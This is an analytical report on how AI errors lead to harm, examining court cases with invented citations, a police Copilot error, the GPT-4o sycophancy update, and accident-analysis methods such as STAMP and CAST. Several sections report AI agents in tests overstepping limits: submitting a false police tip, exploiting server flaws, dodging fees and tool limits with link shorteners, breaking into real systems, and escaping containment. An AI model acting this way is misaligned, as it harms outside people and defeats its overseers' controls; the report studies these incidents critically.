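Suppose people file 1,000 documents with invented citations. Judges notice 900, and the other 100 influence rulings. The losing sides expose the problem in 10 of those rulings, and nobody notices the other 90. The database would then contain 910 cases, of which 10 (about 1%) influenced a ruling, although the true share would be 10%.

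The Georgia case became known because the wife appealed. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* points out that many people in her position would not have the money or energy to appeal, and busy courts are likely to miss more errors when the parties argue little.

Another problem with using the ratio to test the cascade model is that the count of faulty rulings mixes errors that courts took from lawyers' filings with errors that courts produced themselves. Of the three American rulings in the 2025 count, only the one from Georgia contained an error from a party's filing. The other two errors started with court staff.

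An error that stops at the filing can still do harm. The Georgia opinion quotes the judge in *Mata* on the cost to the other side, the loss of court time, and the damage to clients whose lawyers fail to make real arguments for them. But Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right about the law anyway.

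### Errors that spread by copying

The errors described so far each moved along a single route, but in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), the law professor Eldar Haber argues that repeated copying is the greater danger. For example, a lawyer takes an invented case from a chatbot, the brief goes into a collection that colleagues reuse, a court quotes it, and later readers trust the citation because a court has used it. People reuse the flawed information without noticing, and each use makes it look more reliable. Haber contrasts this process, which involves no breakdown, with the accidents studied by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which one breakdown quickly sets off another.

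In the cascade model, each check reduces the number of errors that reach the next level, but copying can increase the number. If each document with an invented case leads to an average of 0.5 more such documents, the error dies out after about two documents in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each leads to more than one on average, the error keeps spreading until somebody stops it.

Haber writes mostly about what could happen, and the cases above show an error being copied only once or twice. The Georgia order repeated two fake cases from a filing. The corrected Mississippi order kept a fake case that should have been removed. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted their fake citations but kept the legal claims those citations had supported, and Vaquill reports that the court refused to accept this as a correction. None of these is an example of a later court relying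 on an invented case because an earlier court had cited it.

Legal publishers have also made copying less likely. When a decision discusses fake cases, the research service Lexis warns readers that the decision contains "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Neals and Wingate said they took the faulty rulings off the record because of the risk of copying, but this also removed the evidence. The appeals court could examine Wingate's original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to one of their filings.

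Haber also argues that the rate of errors rises as models improve, citing a newspaper report from May 2025. The falling counts in 2026 and Charlotin's explanation for them are evidence against this. A weaker, more plausible version of the argument is that people check less when errors are rare and the prose is good, so the remaining errors may spread further.

### A football match that never took place

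A police report in Birmingham led to a dispute over whether an AI error had caused a decision or only supported one. The football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police considered the match high-risk and gave its reasons to the city's safety advisory group, a council-run body of emergency services and other local organisations. One of the force's documents referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

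- On 16 October 2025, Aston Villa announced that the advisory group had told it not to admit any away fans.
- On 6 November, the match took place without them.
- On 6 January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs that the false match had come from a Google search, and denied that the force had used AI.
- On 12 January, he wrote to the committee to correct this. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot.
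- On 14 January, the government published the first findings of the police inspectorate, the official body that reviews police forces in England and Wales.

Checks failed at several levels. The officer who used Copilot did not confirm that the match had happened, although a list of either club's results would have shown that it had not. The force then included the match in a document for the advisory group, which did not notice the error. The force also failed to trace the error correctly while preparing its chief constable to answer questions in Parliament. He said he had honestly believed the explanation about Google.

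The route this false statement took fits the cascade model very well. Copilot's error passed to an officer, then to a police force, and then to a public body whose advice kept thousands of people out of a stadium. Without the correction of 12 January, nobody outside the force would have known that the first step involved AI.

But the inspectorate's findings make it doubtful that the error caused the ban. It concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that the force had wanted to ban the fans and had sought evidence to justify it. The false match was one of several inaccuracies. The force's account of what Dutch police had said about violence around a 2024 Maccabi match in Amsterdam was also much more alarming than the Dutch account. The force's version mattered more to the case for a ban than the false match did, and it did not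 come from Copilot.

The ban would probably have gone ahead without Copilot's error. If Copilot had correctly replied that the two clubs had never met, the force would still have had the Amsterdam material and its existing preference for a ban. The false match may have made the case look stronger to the advisory group, and it could have influenced someone. The force's preference also helps explain why the error survived, since people are less likely to question a claim that helps their argument.

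### The Deloitte report

A real case from Australia began much like the housing story but ended better. The government's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises people on benefits who miss their obligations. Deloitte's report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

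Deloitte and the department both missed these errors in their reviews. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and he immediately suspected that an AI system had made it up. He alerted journalists, who reported the problem in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

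The model's errors therefore passed through an organisation and into an official publication. The department said the recommendations were unchanged, so the errors do not seem to have affected what the government did. This limits the harm, but if a report reaches the same conclusions with its sources removed, a reader can reasonably ask whether the conclusions depended on them.

The errors also came to light partly by luck, because Rudge happened to know the supposed author's work. He had no formal role in checking the report and could read it only because it was public, so the same errors in a confidential report might have gone unnoticed.

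Haber describes a similar case from May 2025, in which a report by the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission cited studies that do not exist, probably because someone had used AI. The government first blamed "formatting issues" and then released a revised version. Outside experts also identified the pattern in this case.

### How often do people accept wrong answers?

In all these cases, somebody accepted a false answer from an AI system. In experiments, researchers can measure how often this happens because they know which answers are wrong.

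In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Many participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who consulted the assistant accepted its wrong answers about 73% of the time. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them.

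In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This led participants to reject more of the wrong answers, but many still accepted them. So carelessness is part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

In the worked example earlier, consultants accepted 1 wrong figure in 10, and 2 of every 1,000 errors led to a bad public decision. If consultants accepted 73% of wrong figures and nothing else changed, about 15 would lead to one (1,000 × 0.73 × 0.1 × 0.2). This probably overstates the risk for professionals. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers, and participants lost little by answering wrongly. They also could not look anything up, whereas a lawyer can search for a case in a legal database in under a minute.

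Evidence from doctors is therefore more relevant. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which were all correct for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

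This effect is smaller than in the puzzle experiments, but the two figures measure different things. The puzzle study's 73% is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, while the doctors' scores cover all six cases, including the three with sound recommendations. The study of doctors is also small, and they were not treating real patients.

A warning does not always help either. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for citing invented cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that, after learning one of his citations was fake, he had promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

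The experiments support the cascade model's account of errors passing easily from an AI model to a person, but they can't support its account of where harm begins, because the researchers introduced the wrong answers themselves. The experiments also leave out everything that might have shaped a real user's behaviour beforehand, such as a firm's rules on checking citations or a police force's preferred outcome.

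### Which predictions do the cases meet?

In all five cases below, a person passed on the false text at every step, which is consistent with the cascade model's prediction that each level acts only through the next. The cases differ on its other three predictions.

| Case | Model failure came first? | Levels followed in order? | Would a better model have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Mostly, though the lawyers' limited access to research came earlier | Yes | Yes |
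| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Probably, though no court has found that AI was involved | Partly: the opinion describes a lawyer and a court but no failure by a firm | Unclear, because the judge might have ruled the same way |
| Wingate's orders | Yes, on the judge's own account | No, because the error began inside the court | It would have prevented the false statements, but perhaps not the injunction |
| West Midlands Police | No, if the force already favoured a ban | Yes | Probably not |
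| Deloitte | Unclear, because little is public about how Deloitte planned and checked the work | Yes | Yes, for the false references |

*Mata* fits the predictions best, but the court in that case caught the error before ruling. In the cases where an institution did make a decision, it is much harder to show that the model's error caused it.

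## When do the causes begin in the organisation?

West Midlands Police seem to have favoured a ban on away fans before Copilot invented a football match, so the incident began before the AI's error. Companies and agencies that build or run AI systems also make important decisions before a model fails, such as what to reward in training and what a system may do without permission. Most incident records omit these decisions, but official inquiries or the companies themselves described them for a chatbot update, a set of AI tests, a benefits system and a robotaxi. These unusual cases can show that harm sometimes begins in the organisation, but not how often.

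### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item about the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

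OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

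- Before 24 April, OpenAI tested the new model. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.
- OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' doubts, and decided to launch.
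- On 24 and 25 April, it released the update.
- On 27 April, it concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt late that night.
- On 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.
- On 2 May, it published its explanation and called the launch "the wrong call".

So one organisational decision, the choice of rewards, helped create the flaw, and another released it to the public.

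A more capable model might not have helped. OpenAI had partly rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing users, and it pleased them, so it needed little repair if repair means making a model better at the task people set for it. A model that learned more effectively from the same rewards might have flattered people even more. Different rewards would probably have prevented the problem, and a test for sycophancy before the launch might have prevented it too.

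The rollback is better evidence for the cascade model. OpenAI replaced the model, kept the same staff and procedures, and reported more balanced answers. If the organisation was the cause, a systems theorist would expect similar trouble to return. But the rollback also reversed the change to the rewards, and OpenAI's next few updates would be a better test of the organisation. Even those updates could not show what the old procedures would have produced, because OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

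Hindsight also makes the testers' doubts look clearer than they were. Some were more worried about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel a model is slightly off before a launch that goes well. If they nearly always do, acting on such comments would stop nearly every launch.

### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a killing, and submitted it.

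- On 18 July, the model sent the tip.
- More than two months later, Anthropic discovered it, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, who cites TechCrunch.
- On 7 October, Anthropic told the police, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports.
- On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, describes.

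The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. If Mitchell's account is right, Anthropic called them at most 19 days after discovering the tip, so most of the delay was in detecting it.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it marked as spam in the website's records and that it never reached officers. If it had passed the spam filter, detectives could have spent nearly twelve weeks with a false lead that only Anthropic could trace.

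This incident began with Anthropic's decision to run the exercise on real web pages, with a live connection and an agent able to submit forms. Practising on copies of the pages would have prevented the tip. The model's behaviour also contributed, since a better model would have recognised that it should not submit an invented example to a murder tip line, and stopped. To address both causes, Anthropic has cut web access and is changing its training.

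The route also differs from the one in the cascade model. The agent sent the false tip straight from the model to an institution, with no user believing it and no manager approving it first. The institution's spam filter was the only check that worked. In the court cases, a person had to copy the invented text into a document. An agent that can submit forms removes that step, and with it the chance that the person will notice something wrong.

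Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to avoid limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", working around a restriction instead of stopping.

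That explanation places the cause in the model. It fits the false tip less well than it fits an agent that dodges a fee, because Anthropic had asked the model to perform tasks on the pages it visited.

### Tests with a live connection

Other tests from 2026 help separate the effect of internet access from the effect of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access. But they were online, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

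In this case the organisational error came before the models did anything wrong, but the wording of an incident record can hide that. The OECD incident monitor entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions the misconfigured tests but classifies the event as a "malfunction" of the AI systems.

Feedback was slow here too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, found three of the incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, staff gathering records for the outside evaluator METR found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

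The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Internet access therefore made the harm possible but not inevitable, and a model that always stayed within its instructions would have caused none.

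Cutting the connection does not fully solve the problem either. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating chained several exploits to escape containment, then compromised another company's infrastructure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on this incident. Because OpenAI had tried to contain the agents, their behaviour explains more of the harm than agent behaviour does in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

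### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI harmed few people, as far as anyone knows. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of families repay childcare benefits, often years' worth at once. The rules for recovering money were older than the algorithm that scored applications for risk. Official inquiries put at least as much weight on those rules as on the algorithm, although accounts of the scandal often concentrate on the algorithm.

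- In 2005, parliament passed a law on income-related benefits that gave officials little room for leniency. The tax authority came to interpret it as all or nothing, so parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs lost the whole benefit.
- In 2013, after news reports about organised benefit fraud, politicians demanded tougher action. The authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies and introduced the risk-scoring model.
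- In 2014, it stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the team suspected of fraud.
- In October 2018, it stopped using nationality to score applications.
- On 23 October 2019, the Council of State, the court that had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, abandoned it.
- On 17 December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The government resigned a month later.

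The scoring model chose applications for officials to check by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Removing nationality would have made the selection fairer, so a better model would have prevented part of the harm.

It would not have changed what happened to the parents whom officials checked. Suppose a family spends €12,000 on childcare and receives €9,000, or 75%, in benefits, but can prove only €11,600 of the spending. A proportionate rule would require the family to repay 75% of the unproven €400, which is €300. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family owes the full €9,000.

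Under such a rule, a more accurate model could do more damage. If officials check 1,000 applications and a better model helps them find small mistakes in 400 instead of 200, twice as many families lose everything.

The case of the Eindhoven parents shows that the harm did not depend on the model. A team of officials had targeted their agency, and the authority stopped the payments without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the authority had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families. An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner later found institutional bias in the team's approach. The authority could also refuse a payment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, however they had first come to officials' attention.

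*Ongekend onrecht* blames parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the courts. Events ran in nearly the reverse order of a cascade. Institutions made and upheld a harsh rule, an organisation enforced it, and a model helped choose some of the people it was applied to.

### Cruise's robotaxi

A crash in San Francisco fits the cascade model better. On 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact sent her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

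Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing. The taxi's software soon predicts that she will be out of its way in time, and the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her in the next lane, in view of the taxi's camera |
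| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane. Immediate braking would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, after detecting that its wheels were slipping |

The investigators found no hardware or software fault. Koopman calls the problem functional insufficiency, meaning the system worked as built but its design could not cope with the situation. That resembles the systems-theoretic idea of harm without a failed part. But the taxi registered a side impact when a person was under the car, which is a wrong output by any ordinary standard, and an error in its map also contributed to the decision to move.

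The design still reflects earlier choices by the organisation. Cruise let its taxis pull over after a collision without waiting for a person's approval. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian by then. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their permission to move. During the investigation, some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic", but the technical investigators thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

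Cruise's handling of the information was a separate failure. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer information about the dragging to regulators. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

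The investigators attributed Cruise's failure to disclose its taxi's error to poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's taxis had caused tension with the city well before the crash by blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews. The error gave the company something to disclose, but does not explain why it didn't.

A better driving system could have prevented both the dragging and the trouble with regulators, since there would have been nothing to disclose. Prompt disclosure would not have helped the pedestrian, though it might have spared Cruise much of what followed, including dismissing many of its leaders and losing 24% of its workforce. By this test, the model failure explains more than the company's silence. However, the incident began with a human driver who had no connection to Cruise or its software.

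### Neglected data

Some organisational causes begin much earlier, in how a company collects and labels the data for its models. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses such as health and farming in India, Africa and the United States. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for data problems that build up and cause harm later.

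In some cases, rain or wind moved a camera or sensor, and a model trained on clean data then performed badly. In others, developers without medical or agricultural training made poor labelling decisions. About a third of the interviewees described conflicting rewards, such as when an employer valued work on models but expected field staff to collect data on top of their normal jobs for little or no extra pay. Problems could take years to appear, and by then they were expensive to fix.

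A data cascade starts earlier than the cascade in the cascade model. An employer underpays for data work, the quality of the data falls, and a model later produces wrong outputs. Improving the model would usually require better data, and so a different decision by the employer.

The 92% is a share of interviewees, not of incidents. The interviewees could draw on their whole careers, and nobody independently verified what had caused each failure. Li and colleagues' more recent count found poor training data in only 5% of incidents, but public reports rarely include how a company gathered its data, so the two results are compatible.

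### Do organisations drift towards failure?

Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that ordinary pressures inside organisations tend to produce disasters. Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the normalisation of deviance, an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until managers overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold.

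Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to delay.
- False assurance treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy means that divisions between teams keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Oversight loses its independence as regulators and companies grow closer.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate the four mechanisms with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, then look for them in AI companies. They point to competition between developers and between the United States and China, reliance on benchmark scores, departures of safety researchers, and companies that write and enforce their own safety rules. NASA and Boeing had decades of experience, whereas the leading AI companies are young and, in Barkett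 and colleagues' view, show all four mechanisms at once.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues make a similar case with a broader set of "unlearned lessons", including constant rush, cultures that discourage bad news, and safety routines performed for their own sake. For example, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in ways pilots did not know about. The paper recommends better procedures, senior safety roles, and rewards for "curmudgeons", staff who habitually look for what could go wrong.

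Neither paper tests its argument. Kroll and colleagues pair each lesson with accidents in which earlier research had already found it. Few of their cases involve machine learning; one that does is an AI model for allocating healthcare. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because they are thoroughly documented, and say that these cannot show how often such dynamics end in failure. Both papers rely on Challenger and the 737 MAX, so some of their agreement is about the same accidents.

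Evidence is missing on organisations that had the same pressures but no disaster. Suppose 90 of 100 companies are constantly rushed, and three of the 100 have a serious accident. Even if rushing makes no difference, there is about a 73% chance that all three accidents happen at rushed companies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone who studied only the accidents would then find that every company involved had been rushed.

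Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found signs of normalised deviance in all five. This makes it more plausible that AI companies are vulnerable too, but the evidence comes from other industries. Their theory is difficult to refute, because they argue that a company can drift towards failure even if it completes every safety process. If drift is compatible with both skipped and completed tests, refuting the theory would require some other kind of evidence.

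The GPT-4o launch is a small piece of direct evidence. OpenAI asked whether it should hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions, so the testers' doubts had to outweigh those results. This is the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe. A proper test would need to record the objections before many launches and check whether launches that went ahead despite serious objections led to more incidents than the rest. AI companies have much of the information this would require, but outsiders don't.

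### The cascade model's reply

A defender of the cascade model could accept that organisations create many of their models' flaws, but argue that harm still spreads outward from a flawed model once it is in use. OpenAI chose the wrong rewards, but nobody outside the company suffered until the model flattered them. This argument is useful in practice because a check that stops a bad output protects people regardless of what caused it.

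On this reply, harm need not begin with the model, but it still spreads by the same route. The Cruise case supports this fairly well, since the error passed from the vehicle to the company's response and then to regulators. The GPT-4o case supports only the first step, because OpenAI's account traces the flattery to individual users, with no sign that it spread through their employers to an institution. The Philadelphia tip skipped the people and organisations in between, and many of the Dutch families were harmed by rules that applied with or without the model.

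An analysis that starts at deployment also leaves out the decision to deploy. When OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts, the flaw already existed, but nobody outside the trial group had encountered it. The harm was easiest to prevent then, and the people who could have prevented it worked for OpenAI.

Users can also influence a model after deployment. The thumbs-up ratings that helped to spoil GPT-4o came from people using ChatGPT. Their ratings favoured agreeable answers, and the company used them to train the next version of the model, which then flattered users more. Individuals had therefore influenced the model, through the organisation, before any harm passed in the other direction.

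## What does a systems-theoretic analysis of an AI incident find?

User ratings sent back to OpenAI helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A control structure can represent this loop more easily than a chain of events can, because it shows feedback going up as well as instructions going down. Researchers have drawn control structures for many systems that use machine learning, mostly to find hazards in advance. Two analysts at Carnegie Mellon University also used the approach to explain a well-known case of harm.

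### The parts of STAMP

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) introduces STAMP, Leveson's accident theory, with the example of air traffic control. If every airline flew any route at any time, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, so somebody has to control the traffic as a whole. Six terms describe how this works:

- A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft.
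- A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard even if they happen to miss each other.
- A safety constraint is a condition that prevents the hazard, here that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.
- A controller enforces the constraint, for example by telling pilots when to climb or turn.
- Feedback tells the controller what is happening, for example through radar and the pilots' replies.
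- A process model is the controller's picture of the situation, such as where each aircraft is and where it is heading.

If the radar shows an aircraft 1,000 feet below its true height, the controller might send a second aircraft to that true height. The instruction would have been safe if the radar had been right, so an analyst using STAMP would ask why the controller believed the wrong height and what could have corrected that belief.

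The hazard is that two aircraft get too close, and the faulty radar is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe hazards without mentioning any component, because an analyst who starts with the radar may overlook other causes.

Missing feedback can also make a person's behaviour look careless when it is not. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although identical pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not show this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best response was to change the software rather than blame the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals.

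Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. He argues that the Dutch childcare benefits system lacked most of these. It based decisions on illegitimate information, had no safeguards, and ignored what a wrong accusation would do to a family. If its designers had considered the effects on families' money and health, they could have written constraints against unjustified accusations. Dobbe directs this criticism at the AI system, but much of it also applies to the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which officials enforced with or without an algorithm.

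### From the theory to a method

STPA uses these ideas to look for hazards before an accident. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and where the system's boundary lies, then list the hazards and safety constraints.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Consider how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe instruction might not have its intended effect.

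In the third step, the analyst checks every control action for the same four problems, which is more systematic than asking what could go wrong. For example, a pilot might need to climb to avoid another aircraft.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The pilot does not climb |
| The action itself creates a hazard | The pilot climbs into the path of a third aircraft |
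| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot climbs too late |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The pilot levels off before reaching a safe height |

The same questions apply to managers' decisions. A hospital manager could fail to withdraw a dangerous product, withdraw a safe one, act too late, or bring the dangerous product back too soon.

Analysts use CAST to examine a loss that has already happened. *Application of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, a study of an incident at the chemical company T2 Laboratories, sets out the method's five steps. The analyst gathers the basic information, draws the control structure, examines how each part of it contributed to the loss, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommends improvements.

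In the third step, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst records each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that led to them and any flaws in its picture of the situation. The notes advise asking "why" instead of "who". If a manager approved a faulty product, for example, the analyst should find out why approval seemed reasonable at the time.

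### An algorithm that chose patients for extra care

Incident 124 in the AI Incident Database is the American healthcare case discussed earlier, in which an algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Walsh and Schulker (2025) analyze it in a set of slides, *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*.

They start with the loss, which is death or injury. The hazard is that the system does not enrol high-risk patients in a programme of extra care, and the safety constraint is that it must enrol them. They then list the events:

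- Health systems created these programmes for patients with complex needs.
- The programmes were expensive, so places were limited.
- Developers trained an algorithm on past insurance claims to predict future costs, as a proxy for medical need.
- Hospitals used the algorithm to give each patient a risk score.
- Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation.
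- A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

The two thresholds gave the algorithm a lot of power over which patients were enrolled. Out of 1,000 patients, it would enrol about 30 and refer about 420 for evaluation. The other 550 would be neither enrolled nor referred, so a sick patient with a low enough score might never come to the attention of a doctor who could correct the mistake.

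In the second step, Walsh and Schulker draw a control structure with four controllers. Administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and engineers train it on past claims. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol them. Patients' clinical data goes back to the algorithm and the doctors.

The third step asks what each controller should have done, what it did, and why.

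| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the harm | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved an algorithm that predicted a poor proxy for need | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on its effects |
| Engineers | Create a model that distributes resources effectively | Chose the proxy | They knew too little about the medical and social context, had no better measure, and got no feedback |
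| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Left some of them out | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Left some of them out | The algorithm made automatic assignments, and the doctors trusted it and had similar biases |

In the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker identify three flaws in the structure as a whole. The first is that the algorithm had too much authority. It could instead have given doctors a recommendation, a score or a list of risk factors, or audited their decisions. Walsh and Schulker warn that these arrangements would work only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias.

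The second flaw is that doctors, administrators and engineers had no feedback telling them how the algorithm was performing in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking how many active chronic conditions the enrolled patients have. If enrolled Black patients had more conditions than enrolled white patients, the hospital could suspect that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled.

Feedback would have helped only if it measured illness, which is what hospitals care about. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs might have found the algorithm accurate and trusted it more.

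The third flaw is poor communication. Administrators and doctors did not know how the algorithm produced its scores, although their medical and social knowledge could have improved its design.

The fifth step produces four recommendations:

1. Include medical experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
2. Train it to predict something other than cost, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
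3. Collect and publish anonymised results of its decisions, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends across groups.
4. Explore other ways to divide the work between the algorithm and doctors.

### What does CAST add to the chain of events?

Walsh and Schulker also summarise the case as a chain of events. Some groups use essential medical services less than others, so their insurance claims do not reflect their needs. The algorithm then underestimates the needs of people in these groups, who miss out on extra care.

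This chain alone gives reason to doubt the cascade model. It begins with unequal use of healthcare, which predates the algorithm, and the longer list of events includes the developers' choice of cost as a proxy. An investigator can therefore show, without using CAST, that the harm did not begin with a model failure. The chain also points to an obvious repair, which is the second recommendation.

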